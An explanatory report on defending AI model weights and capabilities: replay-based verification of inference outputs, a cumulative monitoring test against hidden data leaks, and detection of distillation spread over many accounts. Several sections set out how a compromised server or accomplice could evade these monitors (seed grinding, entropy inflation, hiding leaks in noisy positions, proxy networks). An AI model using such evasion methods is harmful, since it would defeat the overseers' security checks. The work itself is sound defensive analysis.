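Rinberg and colleagues published the scheme in November 2025 and revised the paper in March 2026. They tested two Llama and two Qwen models on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. The maximum leak for the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was below 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send. Smaller models leaked slightly more at the same false-alarm rate, and results were slightly worse with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

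The false-alarm rate is the share of honest tokens that the scheme classes as dangerous. The paper's introduction gives it as 0.01%, but the abstract gives it as 0.01 without the percent sign, which would mean 1%. At 0.01% per token, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a false alarm, but at 1% nearly all of them would. The lower figure is probably intended, since the graphs also measure the rate in percent. That figure still rests on little data, because 0.01% of the roughly 250,000 tokens in the test is only 25 tokens.

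Reducing the leak to 0.5% slows the thief 200-fold, hence the earlier estimate that stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Rinberg and colleagues give the traffic as "1000Gb" a day, which strictly means gigabits. At that rate the unchecked theft would take eight days, so their one-day figure is right only if they meant gigabytes.

The baseline is a thief who can send any token, and so can send about 17 bits per token. Someone would soon notice, because the answers would be gibberish. The next table adds a thief who has to get past a perfect text filter. It assumes 1 TB of text a day, or 250 billion tokens at four bytes each.

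| Check on the answers | Most a thief can hide per token | Per day | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take 36 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 bits | 530 GB | 2 days | 2 hours |
| Perfect text filter, ordinary prompts | 0.39 bits | 12 GB | 82 days | 3 days |
| Replay | 0.085 bits | 2.7 GB | About a year | 14 days |
| Replay, with the seed kept from the thief's accomplice | 0.02 bits | 0.6 GB | 4.4 years | 58 days |

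Rinberg and colleagues' figure of 200 days is shorter than the year in the table because it is based on 0.5% of the full terabyte, or 5 GB a day.

On ordinary prompts, replay is only four or five times better than the best possible text filter. The comparison is rough because the 0.39 bits came from a different set of prompts. Replay has a bigger advantage when a customer working with the thief asks for unpredictable text. A filter can't distinguish random-looking stolen data from a genuine random-looking answer, but replay still can because the seed determines what the answer should be.

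An accomplice can also weaken replay. Kezins (2026) tested six models in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* and found that a thief who controls the prompts can cut the slowdown from over 200-fold to between 60- and 118-fold. At 60-fold, the 36 GB budget would last only about four days. Kezins recommends adjusting the threshold at each position to the model's uncertainty there, instead of setting it once from innocent traffic.

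### Keeping the seed secret

The first three rows of the table cover an accomplice who knows the seed and can work out which tokens were acceptable. An accomplice without the seed can't tell which tokens the thief was free to choose. Rinberg and colleagues prove tighter limits for this second case, using a simplified model in which 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one.

One of the limits, Theorem 5.3, is slightly more than 0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token. The theorem assumes that the seed is too long to smuggle out inside the answer, that the random numbers depend on the tokens already chosen, and that the server has too little time to try many versions of an answer to find one with more free choices.

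Theorem 5.2 adds a stricter condition, that the server must ask a trusted machine for the random numbers one token at a time, so it should give an even lower limit. But at the same values the printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token, which is 40 times looser and exceeds the 0.39 bits that the text could hide with no replay. The formula seems to treat a bit that is random 98% of the time as one that is wrong 98% of the time. A bit that is nearly always wrong would carry almost as much information as a correct one, because the receiver could reverse it. Correcting this would give about 0.0003 bits per token. Until someone checks the proof, 0.02 is the safer figure to plan with.

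Both limits depend on the simplified model. Rinberg and colleagues say it is unclear how well that model fits real systems, since a thief might find prompts with more free choices or predict where those choices will occur.

### How many answers to replay

The company can replay a random sample of messages. If a fraction *p* of messages contain hidden data and the company picks *n* messages at random, the chance that the sample includes none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When 1% of messages contain hidden data, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. According to Rinberg and colleagues, a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. These sample sizes don't depend on the total traffic, so at 500 million messages a day, the larger sample would be only one message in 40,000.

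Replaying a message that contains hidden data may not reveal the data. A thief who sends only acceptable tokens can pass every replay, and only the maximum leak limits how much they can steal. Sampling messages for replay catches thieves who exceed that limit by hiding a lot of data in a few messages, hoping that nobody replays them.

At 17 bits per token, a 500-token message holds about 1 KB, so the thief would need about 34 million messages to take 36 GB. Spread over two years, that is one message in 11,000. If the company replayed 50,000 random messages a day, or 0.01% of its traffic, it would have a 99% chance each day of picking at least one of the thief's messages, and the replay would show wrong tokens throughout that message. If the thief instead sent all 34 million in a single day, they would make up 7% of the traffic, and the first few hundred replays would almost certainly include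 one. Catching it would help only if the company ran the replays within minutes rather than overnight.

### What the company has to trust

The limits hold only if several other parts of the system are secure. The table lists the main assumptions that Rinberg and colleagues make.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The verification server runs the right code | The server can approve any answer |
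| The log matches what customers received | The thief logs an honest answer and sends a different one |
| The thief can't predict or influence which answers the company replays | The thief hides data only in answers that nobody will check |
| The verification server doesn't leak the weights | The thief takes the weights from there |
| The thief can't choose or influence the seeds | Answers can carry stolen data and still match perfectly |

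They also assume that every answer matches a request and that no information leaks through timing or other side channels. The ledger and the gateway have to ensure both conditions.

The verification server is easier to protect than the inference servers because it doesn't have to be fast. The company can give it simple code that rarely changes, run it on separate hardware under a separate team, and keep it off the network most of the time. It only sends out verdicts, so its upload cap can be very low. To protect the logs, the company should have the gateway, rather than the inference servers, write them in the same append-only form as the ledger.

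The seeds need protection too. If a compromised server could try 1,000 seeds for each answer and send whichever result encoded the next piece of stolen data, it could leak about 10 bits per answer without causing any mismatches on replay. At 500 million answers a day, it could leak about 625 MB a day. Computing so many versions would leave traces in the computing records, but a few retries might not. A trusted machine should therefore issue each seed for a single request, and limit and record any retries.

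This conflicts with another use of replay, which is letting customers check for themselves that they got the model they paid for. Karvonen and colleagues want providers to let customers set the seed for this purpose. Rinberg and colleagues advise against customer-set seeds because a customer could be an accomplice. A company that wants both uses of replay could let customers set the seed only for open models, whose weights are already public. Customers can't replay a secret model anyway, since they don't have its weights.

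Even when every assumption holds, replay only confirms that the trusted copy of the model would have given the same answer. If someone had trained the model to reveal its own weights, the replay would match. It would also match during distillation, because a rival receives exactly the tokens that the model should have produced.

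## Running a cumulative test on replayed outputs

Replay gives each token a score, but a thief who stays close to ordinary rounding noise leaves too little evidence in any one answer to justify an investigation. The company has to add up evidence over many answers without eventually raising a false alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built an e-process for this, which updates after every complete response. Its chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 1%, as long as innocent traffic keeps behaving as it did during calibration.

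### Seven events to watch for

Counting the responses that contain at least one token mismatch is simplest, but it works badly because innocent responses often contain one too. In tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, 41% to 87% of innocent responses contained a mismatch, depending on the model.

A mismatch is more informative when the choice of token wasn't close. In "the cat sat" example, the top two totals were 3.5 and 3.1, so the margin between them was 0.4. On replay, 10% to 40% of innocent tokens with the narrowest margins mismatched, compared with fewer than 0.1% of those with the widest margins.

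The test therefore checks each response for seven events. One is a mismatch at any margin, and the other six are mismatches at or above specific margins. For Llama-3.2-3B, those margins are about 0.04, 0.12, 0.24, 0.47, 1.05 and 2.29. A mismatch at a margin of 0.4 would trigger four events: the one for any margin and the ones for 0.04, 0.12 and 0.24.

The defender doesn't know whether a thief will cause many mismatches at narrow margins or a few at wide ones, so the test uses seven levels to cover both. A response counts only once towards each event, however many mismatches it contains. This discards some information but avoids assuming that the tokens in a response are independent.

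### From events to evidence

The company first replays some responses from a period when it trusts the server, and counts how many trigger each event. The observed fraction could be low by luck, so the test uses an upper bound, *q*, instead. If the event's true innocent rate were *q*, there would be only a 0.07% chance of a count this low. With seven events, there is at least a 99.5% chance that all seven bounds are at least as high as the true innocent rates.

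During monitoring, each event has its own running evidence, which starts at 1. After each response, the test multiplies it by:

factor = 1 + *λ* × (*A* − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the response triggered the event and 0 if it didn't. The stake, *λ*, depends on *r*, an estimate of how often earlier responses triggered the event:

*λ* = (*r* − *q*) / (*q* × (1 − *q*))

If *r* is below *q*, the stake is zero and the evidence doesn't change. Capping the stake at 0.5/*q* prevents one quiet response from reducing the evidence by more than half.

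Suppose *q* is 5.6% and the event occurred in 10% of earlier responses. The stake is then about 0.82, so a response that triggers the event multiplies the evidence by 1.78, and one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.95. If the true rate were 5.6%, these factors would average 1 and the evidence would not tend to grow. At a true rate of 10%, it grows by about 1.5% per response.

The test averages the evidence from the seven events and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200. If the bounds are right, innocent traffic has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching that level, by Ville's inequality. Adding the 0.5% chance that a bound is too low gives the overall limit of 1%. Averaging reduces the test's sensitivity only a little, because one event can trigger the alarm by itself if its evidence reaches 1,400.

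### Thieves without the seed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four open models on prompts from real chatbot conversations, with responses of up to 512 tokens. For each model, they used 125 innocent responses to set the margin levels and another 125 to calculate the bounds. They tested the monitor on 250 different prompts, once with innocent responses and once for each simulated attack. To see how much the order of responses mattered, they sampled with replacement from each set to create 1,000 streams of 250 responses.

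The test never gave a false alarm. In the original order, its evidence on innocent traffic never rose above about 1.2, far below the alarm level of 200.

It also caught every stream from an attacker who couldn't see the sampling seed. The last column below is a rough estimate based on the leak rate and the average length of an innocent answer.

| Model | Leak, bits per token | Median responses before alarm | Data lost by then |
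|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.105 | 6 | 16 bytes |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.159 | 10 | 63 bytes |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.183 | 9 | 92 bytes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.120 | 14 | 59 bytes |

These losses are negligible for weights, but three of them are larger than a 32-byte encryption key.

The result also depends on hiding the seed from the compromised server, which normally needs it to choose tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest either moving the choice of token to an isolated machine or using a protocol in which the server commits to its choice before the seed becomes visible. A company that does neither should expect results closer to those in the next table.

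### Thieves with the seed

An attacker who knows the seed can work out where an innocent mismatch would be most plausible and confine the theft to those positions. This lowers the leak rate but makes the theft harder to detect. The table shows the share of streams that triggered an alarm within 250 responses at three leak rates, which differ slightly between models.

| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
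|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.0069 bits per token | 46% at 0.0182 | 100% at 0.0357 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.0096 | 0% at 0.0238 | 2% at 0.0464 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.0103 | 100% at 0.0258 | 100% at 0.0474 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.0068 | 0% at 0.0165 | 0% at 0.0304 |

On Qwen3-32B, the test caught a leak of 0.0258 bits per token after a median of 85 responses, by which time the thief had taken about 120 bytes. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught a slightly faster leak of 0.0304 bits per token within 250 responses. The thief took only about 270 bytes in those responses, but at the 250 billion tokens a day assumed earlier, the same rate would leak nearly 1 GB a day.

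Both simulated attackers relied on an accomplice who received the model's probabilities for its top candidate tokens along with each answer. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found no field for these probabilities in Anthropic's interface, and Google marks its equivalent fields as deprecated for Gemini 3.x. Withholding the probabilities would block the tested attacks, though a thief could still leak data more slowly without them.

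### An unfair comparison

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues compared their test with a rule based on the safe, suspicious and dangerous classes that Rinberg and colleagues had proposed. The rule raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. It gave a false alarm on at least 98% of innocent streams for every model, and caught none of the attackers who lacked the seed.

But Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how a company should combine token scores, so the alarm rule in this comparison is a later interpretation of their scheme. The rule was also almost certain to raise a false alarm over a long stream. If 0.01% of innocent tokens look dangerous, a stream of 250 responses containing about 52,000 tokens should produce about five false alarms on average, and the chance of getting none is about 0.5%. A fairer comparison would use a rule that counts dangerous-looking tokens and raises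 an alarm when there are significantly more than usual.

More surprisingly, the rule raised alarms on innocent streams but not on those from attackers without the seed. A token counts as dangerous only if it ranks low in the model's raw scores and the replay doesn't reproduce it. Honest sampling occasionally picks a low-ranked token, but these attackers never used one. Counting more carefully wouldn't fix this, because the attackers' answers contain no dangerous tokens to count.

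### Noise differs between models

The models with the noisiest innocent output were also the ones on which the attackers with the seed escaped. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured this noise on the 250 innocent test responses:

| Model | Tokens that mismatched | Responses with a mismatch | Average mismatches per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 2.5 |
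| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 4.6 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 5.5 |

The total number of mismatches matters less than the margins at which they occur. Qwen3-32B had a mismatch in more of its responses than Qwen3-30B-A3B, yet theft from it was easier to detect. On the two noisier models, more of the innocent mismatches occurred at wide margins, which raised the bounds for the most informative events.

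Both of those are mixture-of-experts models, in which a tiny rounding error could send a token to a different expert and so have a large effect. This plausibly explains the noise, but four models aren't enough to establish it, because they also differ in origin, size and software. Size alone doesn't explain the noise, since OLMoE is one of the smaller models and is the noisiest.

Detection also depends on hardware and software. When the checking machine had the same GPU and software as the server, Karvonen and colleagues could reliably detect even the smallest faults in Qwen3-30B-A3B from a few thousand tokens, which they couldn't always do across mixed hardware. They also left an honest setup with different serving software out of their main results, because its deviations were as large as those from deliberately storing some of the model's working data at lower precision. In effect, they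 had to decide how much deviation to accept as honest.

A company with several kinds of server should therefore calibrate each kind separately. Suppose an event occurs in 1% of innocent responses on new chips and 19% on old ones, with equal traffic on each. The pooled rate would be 10%, so a thief using the new chips could raise the rate on those chips tenfold without exceeding the pooled rate.

### The cost of a short calibration

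With only 125 calibration responses, the bounds are loose. If none of the 125 triggers an event, its bound is still the value of *q* at which (1 − *q*)^125 = 0.005/7, or about 5.6%. The table gives the bounds for 125 and 12,500 responses:

| Innocent responses that triggered the event | Bound from 125 responses | Bound from 12,500 responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 0.06% |
| 8% | 19% | 8.8% |
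| 40% | 55% | 41% |

A loose bound doesn't cause false alarms, but it can delay or prevent the detection of a thief. Suppose an event never occurred during calibration and a thief makes it occur in 5% of responses. With 125 calibration responses, that event will never build up lasting evidence, because 5% is below the bound. With 12,500, its evidence would reach 1,400 after roughly 40 responses. If the thief triggers the event in 10% of responses, the longer calibration reduces the delay from about 490 responses to about 17.

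The short calibration may therefore explain part of the failure on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model's innocent noise would let a thief hide some data however long the calibration, but the loose bounds let the thief hide additional data. Repeating the experiment with 12,500 calibration responses would show how much each contributes. A service that handles 500 million messages a day produces 12,500 responses in about two seconds, and replaying them would take little compute.

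The bound also limits what the test can detect when only some responses carry stolen data. In the experiment, every response in an attack stream carried stolen data. A real thief might control one server in 100 and so affect at most 1% of the company's responses. A single test for the whole service, with a 5.6% bound, would have almost no chance of catching that thief, however much data each response carried.

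Running a separate test for each server solves this, as it did for traffic volumes. To keep the same overall false-alarm limit with 1,000 servers, the company would have to raise the alarm level from 200 to 200,000. With the longer calibration, this would add only about 16 responses to the delay in detecting the thief who triggers an event in 10% of responses. The servers can share one set of bounds if they run the same hardware and software and handle similar prompts.

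### From 250 responses to a real service

A service with 500 million messages a day sends 250 responses in about 0.04 seconds. If it replays 50,000 random messages a day, it checks 250 in about seven minutes. The experiment therefore shows how quickly the test reacts to an attack, but gives little evidence of how it would perform over months.

Checking only a sample of responses lets the thief get more data out before an alarm. If the company replays one response in 10,000, the thief in the Qwen3-30B-A3B row of the first results table gets about 0.6 MB out before the fourteenth replay, instead of 59 bytes. This is still tiny compared with a budget of 36 GB.

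A theft that starts late is a bigger problem. The experiment didn't test this, since all its attacks began with the first response. The estimate *r* is an average over every response since monitoring began, so after a long innocent period, the test doesn't start betting until the theft has raised that average above the bound. Suppose an event with a 5.6% bound occurred in 1% of responses during a year of innocent traffic, and a thief then raises the rate to 20%. The average wouldn't pass 5.6% for nearly four months.

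The company could easily fix this by estimating *r* from the last few hundred responses. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold, because it requires only that the company set each stake before seeing the next response and keep it between zero and the cap. The test would sometimes bet on a chance cluster of innocent events and lose a little evidence, but it would react to a new theft much sooner. Restarting the e-process regularly, as Shin and colleagues proposed, would also work, but the company would lose the limit on the probability of ever giving a false alarm.

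### When innocent traffic changes

The 1% limit assumes that prompts, models, hardware and software stay the same after calibration. On a real service they change constantly.

Longer answers alone could cause a false alarm. If one legitimate token in 10,000 triggers a wide-margin event, about 2% of 200-token answers and 18% of 2,000-token answers will contain one. A test calibrated on short answers with a bound of 5.6% would give a false alarm after about 80 of the longer ones. To avoid this, the company could calibrate the test separately for different answer lengths, or count events per 200-token block instead of per response.

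Customers can also change the mix of prompts on purpose. An accomplice who sent many prompts that produce noisy but innocent answers could set off false alarms until the security team stopped trusting the test. The guarantee doesn't cover this because it applies to the average over the calibration prompts, not to each prompt.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also ran one request at a time, whereas a busy server processes requests in batches. According to Rinberg and colleagues, the changing size of those batches is the most common source of rounding noise. Gond, Kamath and colleagues explain in *LLM-42* that turning off this batching severely reduces the number of requests a server can handle. A commercial service will therefore probably have more innocent mismatches than the experiment did, which would make theft harder to detect.

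The company should calibrate at realistic load and repeat the calibration after every software update. To avoid recording a theft as normal, it can calibrate on a clean, isolated machine, using copies of recent prompts sent at the rate a real server receives them.

### How far to trust the results

The absence of false alarms in 1,000 streams is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the streams for a model were drawn from the same 250 innocent responses. If one innocent response in 1,000 is very unusual, there is a 78% chance that the 250 include none like it, and resampling can't add one. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the streams aren't independent runs. Support for the 1% limit comes instead from the mathematical proof, which assumes that innocent traffic stays the same.

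The detection results have the same weakness, because "100% of streams" means that one set of 250 attacked responses triggered an alarm in every reshuffling. Against attackers without the seed, the alarms came so early that a different set of prompts probably wouldn't change the outcome. The 46% figure for Llama is much less certain, since a few unusual responses could change it a lot.

Searches up to December 2026 found no independent replication. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored this work and both replay studies it builds on, so the evidence for the whole approach comes from a small group of researchers.

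The same three researchers wrote a companion paper, *A conformal layer for fixed-seed LLM inference verification*, for an IEEE workshop scheduled for 7–11 December 2026 in Sendai, Japan. Conformal methods set an alarm threshold by ranking new scores against scores from innocent cases, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues describe two uses for these methods, one of which is to equalise the false-alarm rate per token between predictable and unpredictable text, so that positions with many plausible words don't produce most of the alarms. Kezins recommended a similar change.

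The other is a test of individual responses. It controls the false-alarm rate for a single test, so it would suit an investigator checking one suspicious answer, but not continuous monitoring.

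## Detecting capability extraction spread over many accounts

To detect distillation, the company has to look at who is asking and what they ask for. Replay can't reveal it, because the answers a rival collects are genuine. A rival can spread its questions over thousands of accounts, so the company also has to work out which accounts belong together.

### Recovering weights through queries

Queries usually reveal what a model can do, but they have also revealed weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) demonstrated this for the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

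The internal state is a list of *h* numbers, typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more. Each token's score is a weighted sum of the same *h* numbers, so complete lists of scores can differ in only *h* independent ways. Someone with enough complete lists can therefore work out *h* and reconstruct the final layer, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. Some commercial interfaces made this possible by returning the probabilities of the top few tokens and letting customers adjust any token's score.

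Carlini and co-authors recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. They also found the hidden dimension (the width of the model's internal layers) of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that its final layer would cost less than $2,000 to extract. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The most direct defence is to stop customers from both adjusting token scores and receiving token probabilities in the same request.

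A thief who has only the final layer can't run the model. In a model with 1 trillion weights, an *h* of 16,000 and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, that layer would contain 3.2 billion weights, or about 0.3% of the total. Distillation copies none of the weights, but it can transfer abilities from the whole model.

### What the companies have reported

Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A customer's question reveals little about what they will do with the answer.

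In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for use in training | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, request metadata |
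| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

The average is about 670 exchanges per account. Over three months, that would be about seven a day, which is fewer than many ordinary customers send. But accounts differed widely. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

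Other American developers made similar complaints that month. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter of 12 February in which OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese companies were using unauthorised resellers and "third-party routers" to get around its restrictions. OpenAI said the companies had also moved beyond collecting its model's reasoning, to pipelines that generate training data, clean it and use it to teach a model which answers are better. Google reported one campaign of over 100,000 prompts that aimed to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

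The US government's accusations followed in September in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development.

Two details in the advisory are reasons to treat its lists of distilled models with caution. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use. These problems don't disprove the advisory's main accusation.

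Anthropic's own figures grew sharply over the year. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's counts for five of the seven accused companies, and the daily averages below are calculated from those counts.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
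|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic attributed about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek over the two weeks in July as it had in February. The counts don't show whether DeepSeek was sending far more queries or Anthropic had become better at linking accounts to it.

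The counts also include exchanges that may not have produced training data. The advisory says MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic found that some queries to Moonshot's Kimi models went to Claude instead. Moonshot could have saved those answers for training, but it might only have been using Claude to serve its customers. But the counts leave out any campaign that Anthropic didn't detect.

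All these figures come from the affected companies and the US government, and the underlying account records aren't public. Anthropic also has a policy interest, since it supports controls on chip exports to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them.

### Why a limit on each account fails

Suppose a company allows each account 500 requests a day. A rival opens 200 accounts and sends 300 requests a day from each. If half the answers are duplicates or too trivial to be useful, the rival gets 30,000 useful training examples a day. The illustrative loss budget given earlier was 50,000 useful examples per linked group.

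| | One account | All 200 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 300 | 60,000 |
| Useful examples per day | 150 | 30,000 |
| Budget of 50,000 reached on | Day 334 | Day 2 |

If the company halves the limit to 250 requests a day, the rival needs only 40 more accounts to keep the same volume. But every legitimate customer who sends between 250 and 500 requests has to stop early or pay for a higher limit.

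Pooling the accounts makes the excess obvious. Suppose comparable customers average 200 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 150. A single account sending 300 is two-thirds of a standard deviation above average. For 200 independent accounts, the expected total is 40,000 and the standard deviation is 150 × √200, or about 2,100. The rival's 200 accounts, sending 300 requests each, total 60,000, which is more than nine standard deviations above the expected total.

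This calculation works only if the company grouped the accounts by something other than volume. If it picked the 200 busiest accounts from a million customers, their total would be far above average even with no theft.

### Testing the pattern of prompts

In 2019, Mika Juuti and colleagues published PRADA, an early detector designed mainly for image classifiers, which looked for unusual patterns in a customer's queries instead of counting them. PRADA compared each new image with the customer's earlier images that the model had put in the same class, and measured the distance to the most similar one. In ordinary use, these distances roughly followed a bell curve. The extraction methods of the time distorted the curve because they generated many artificial images by making small changes to a few originals. PRADA raised an alarm when the distances no longer fitted the curve.

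PRADA caught all the extraction attacks that Juuti and colleagues tested, with no false alarms on their samples of innocent use. But it relied on the attacks' use of artificial images. A thief who sends ordinary photographs can produce ordinary distances between queries, and one who has to use artificial images can add harmless queries to bring the distances back to a bell curve. PRADA also keeps a separate history for each customer, so splitting the queries over many accounts leaves little to test in each one.

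Extraction is harder to detect on chatbots because a distiller can ask questions that a real customer might ask. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely, which a single customer could easily send. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability, arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

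To find such variations, a company can remove the parts of each prompt that change, such as names and figures, and compare what remains. This catches reused templates but misses prompts that express the same meaning in different words. The company can catch more of these by using a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can then group prompts with similar lists and check whether many supposedly unrelated accounts sent prompts in the same group.

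Some requests are suspicious because of what they ask for. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces worked solutions to train on, even when the model's developer hides its original reasoning. Anthropic built a classifier to look for such requests, but teachers and students also have good reasons to ask for worked solutions.

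### Linking accounts

Similar prompts alone are weak evidence that two accounts belong together. Anthropic combined several kinds of evidence, and most of them have innocent explanations.

| Evidence | Reported example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt content | Variations of one prompt across hundreds of accounts | A popular template or a class assignment |
| Timing | Synchronised traffic from DeepSeek's accounts | Office hours or scheduled jobs |
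| Payment | Payment methods shared between accounts | An employer paying for its staff |
| Network and metadata | Request details that matched Moonshot staff | A shared office network |
| Response to a new model | MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours | Customers who always want the newest model |

Distillers can hide some of this evidence. The advisory says third-party services that pass requests to several models automatically obscure details about the user. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that some companies automatically strip identifying metadata from requests and use a central system to choose the cheapest route. Prompts are probably harder to disguise than payment details, because the distiller needs answers on particular subjects.

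Proxy services, which resell access to models, can disguise even the extraction prompts by mixing them with prompts from unrelated customers. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Each account's traffic in such a network may look like that of several ordinary people.

The way traffic moves between accounts can still expose the network. The advisory describes systems that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. If a company closes 20 accounts and another 20 immediately take over the same kinds of work, it has good evidence that the same operator controls both sets, because ordinary customers don't take over a stranger's unfinished work. A distiller could avoid this link by waiting a few days, but that would slow the campaign.

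The agencies also recommend comparing how much each subscription costs with how much it is used. According to SecureWorld, StepFun gave its employees access through pools of premium subscriptions and balanced the load between them. A personal subscription that runs at its maximum all night, or a new account that reaches its maximum on the first day, probably has more than one user. Neither pattern identifies the users, so the provider still has to look for links to other accounts.

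### How rare a coincidence has to be

Large companies have so many customers that even unlikely coincidences happen often. Suppose a service has 1 million accounts, a campaign controls 1,000 of them, and any two innocent accounts have a one-in-100,000 chance of sharing some feature, such as a particular combination of software settings.

A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so the company should expect about 5 million innocent matches. The campaign's accounts form only about 500,000 pairs. Even if all of those pairs match, more than 90% of the matches will be false.

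Chains of links make this worse. If A matches B and B matches C, a simple program groups all three, even if A and C have nothing in common. With 5 million random links among a million customers, each account would have ten links on average, and nearly all the accounts would end up in the same group. Random links start to join a large part of the customer base once accounts average more than one link each, which in this example happens when the chance of an innocent match between two accounts exceeds one in a million.

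Requiring two independent matches works much better. If two unrelated accounts have a one-in-100,000 chance of each match, they have a one-in-10-billion chance of both, and the expected number of false links falls from 5 million to about 50.

Real features are seldom independent, however. Employees of one company may share a payment card, a network, a prompt template and working hours because they work together. Multiplying the four probabilities would make an ordinary office look almost certain to be conspiring. The AI company should treat features with a common cause as one piece of evidence, and test its linking rules on groups known to be innocent, such as offices and universities.

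Requiring each account to match several members of a group before joining it can also break chains of linked accounts. This keeps one shared café network from putting two unrelated businesses in the same group, but it will also leave out some accounts that belong to the campaign.

### What wrong links do to customers

Suppose 400 students take the same university course. They use the campus network, start from the teacher's prompt and ask for worked solutions in the week before a deadline. If each collects 150 different answers, the group collects 60,000, which exceeds the budget of 50,000. An automatic ban would cut off all 400 just before their work is due.

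The total alone doesn't distinguish the students from the 200-account campaign. The company would also need to know that the students belong to a real university and that their use is likely to stop after the deadline. It could ask the university to confirm the course before taking action. But Anthropic says distillers commonly exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up accounts, so it tightened verification for all three. Honest students, researchers and small companies therefore have to prove more about themselves than other customers.

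If a tenth of a proxy network's requests are for distillation, closing all its accounts also cuts off the people who sent the other nine-tenths. Many of them may have broken the terms of service by using a reseller, even if they weren't distilling the model.

The agencies recommend making answers slightly less useful without telling the suspected distiller. SecureWorld gives reduced reasoning depth and changes in style as examples. It warns that this could affect legitimate heavy users, who may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers. Unlike a banned customer, who can appeal, a customer who gets slightly worse code may blame the model or never notice.

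Secret changes may not fool distillers for long either, since the advisory says they already use quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A distiller could send the same difficult questions through a trusted account and compare the answers. Ordinary customers would have little reason to do this.

### Keeping a total for each group

Once the company has linked accounts, it should keep one total for the whole group. Like the budget for weights, this total shouldn't reset. Anthropic says new accounts replace banned ones, so if the total did reset, a distiller could collect nearly 50,000 examples from each new set.

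When the company links accounts late, it should include their past use in the group's total. Suppose 100 accounts each collected 400 useful examples before the company connected them. The group has already collected 40,000 of the 50,000 examples it is allowed, so starting its count at zero would nearly double the permitted loss. Counting past use requires the company to keep enough information about old prompts to recognise useful examples, which conflicts with customers' interest in having their conversations deleted. Anonymous template counts would need less storage and reveal less about customers, but would make mistaken links harder to correct.

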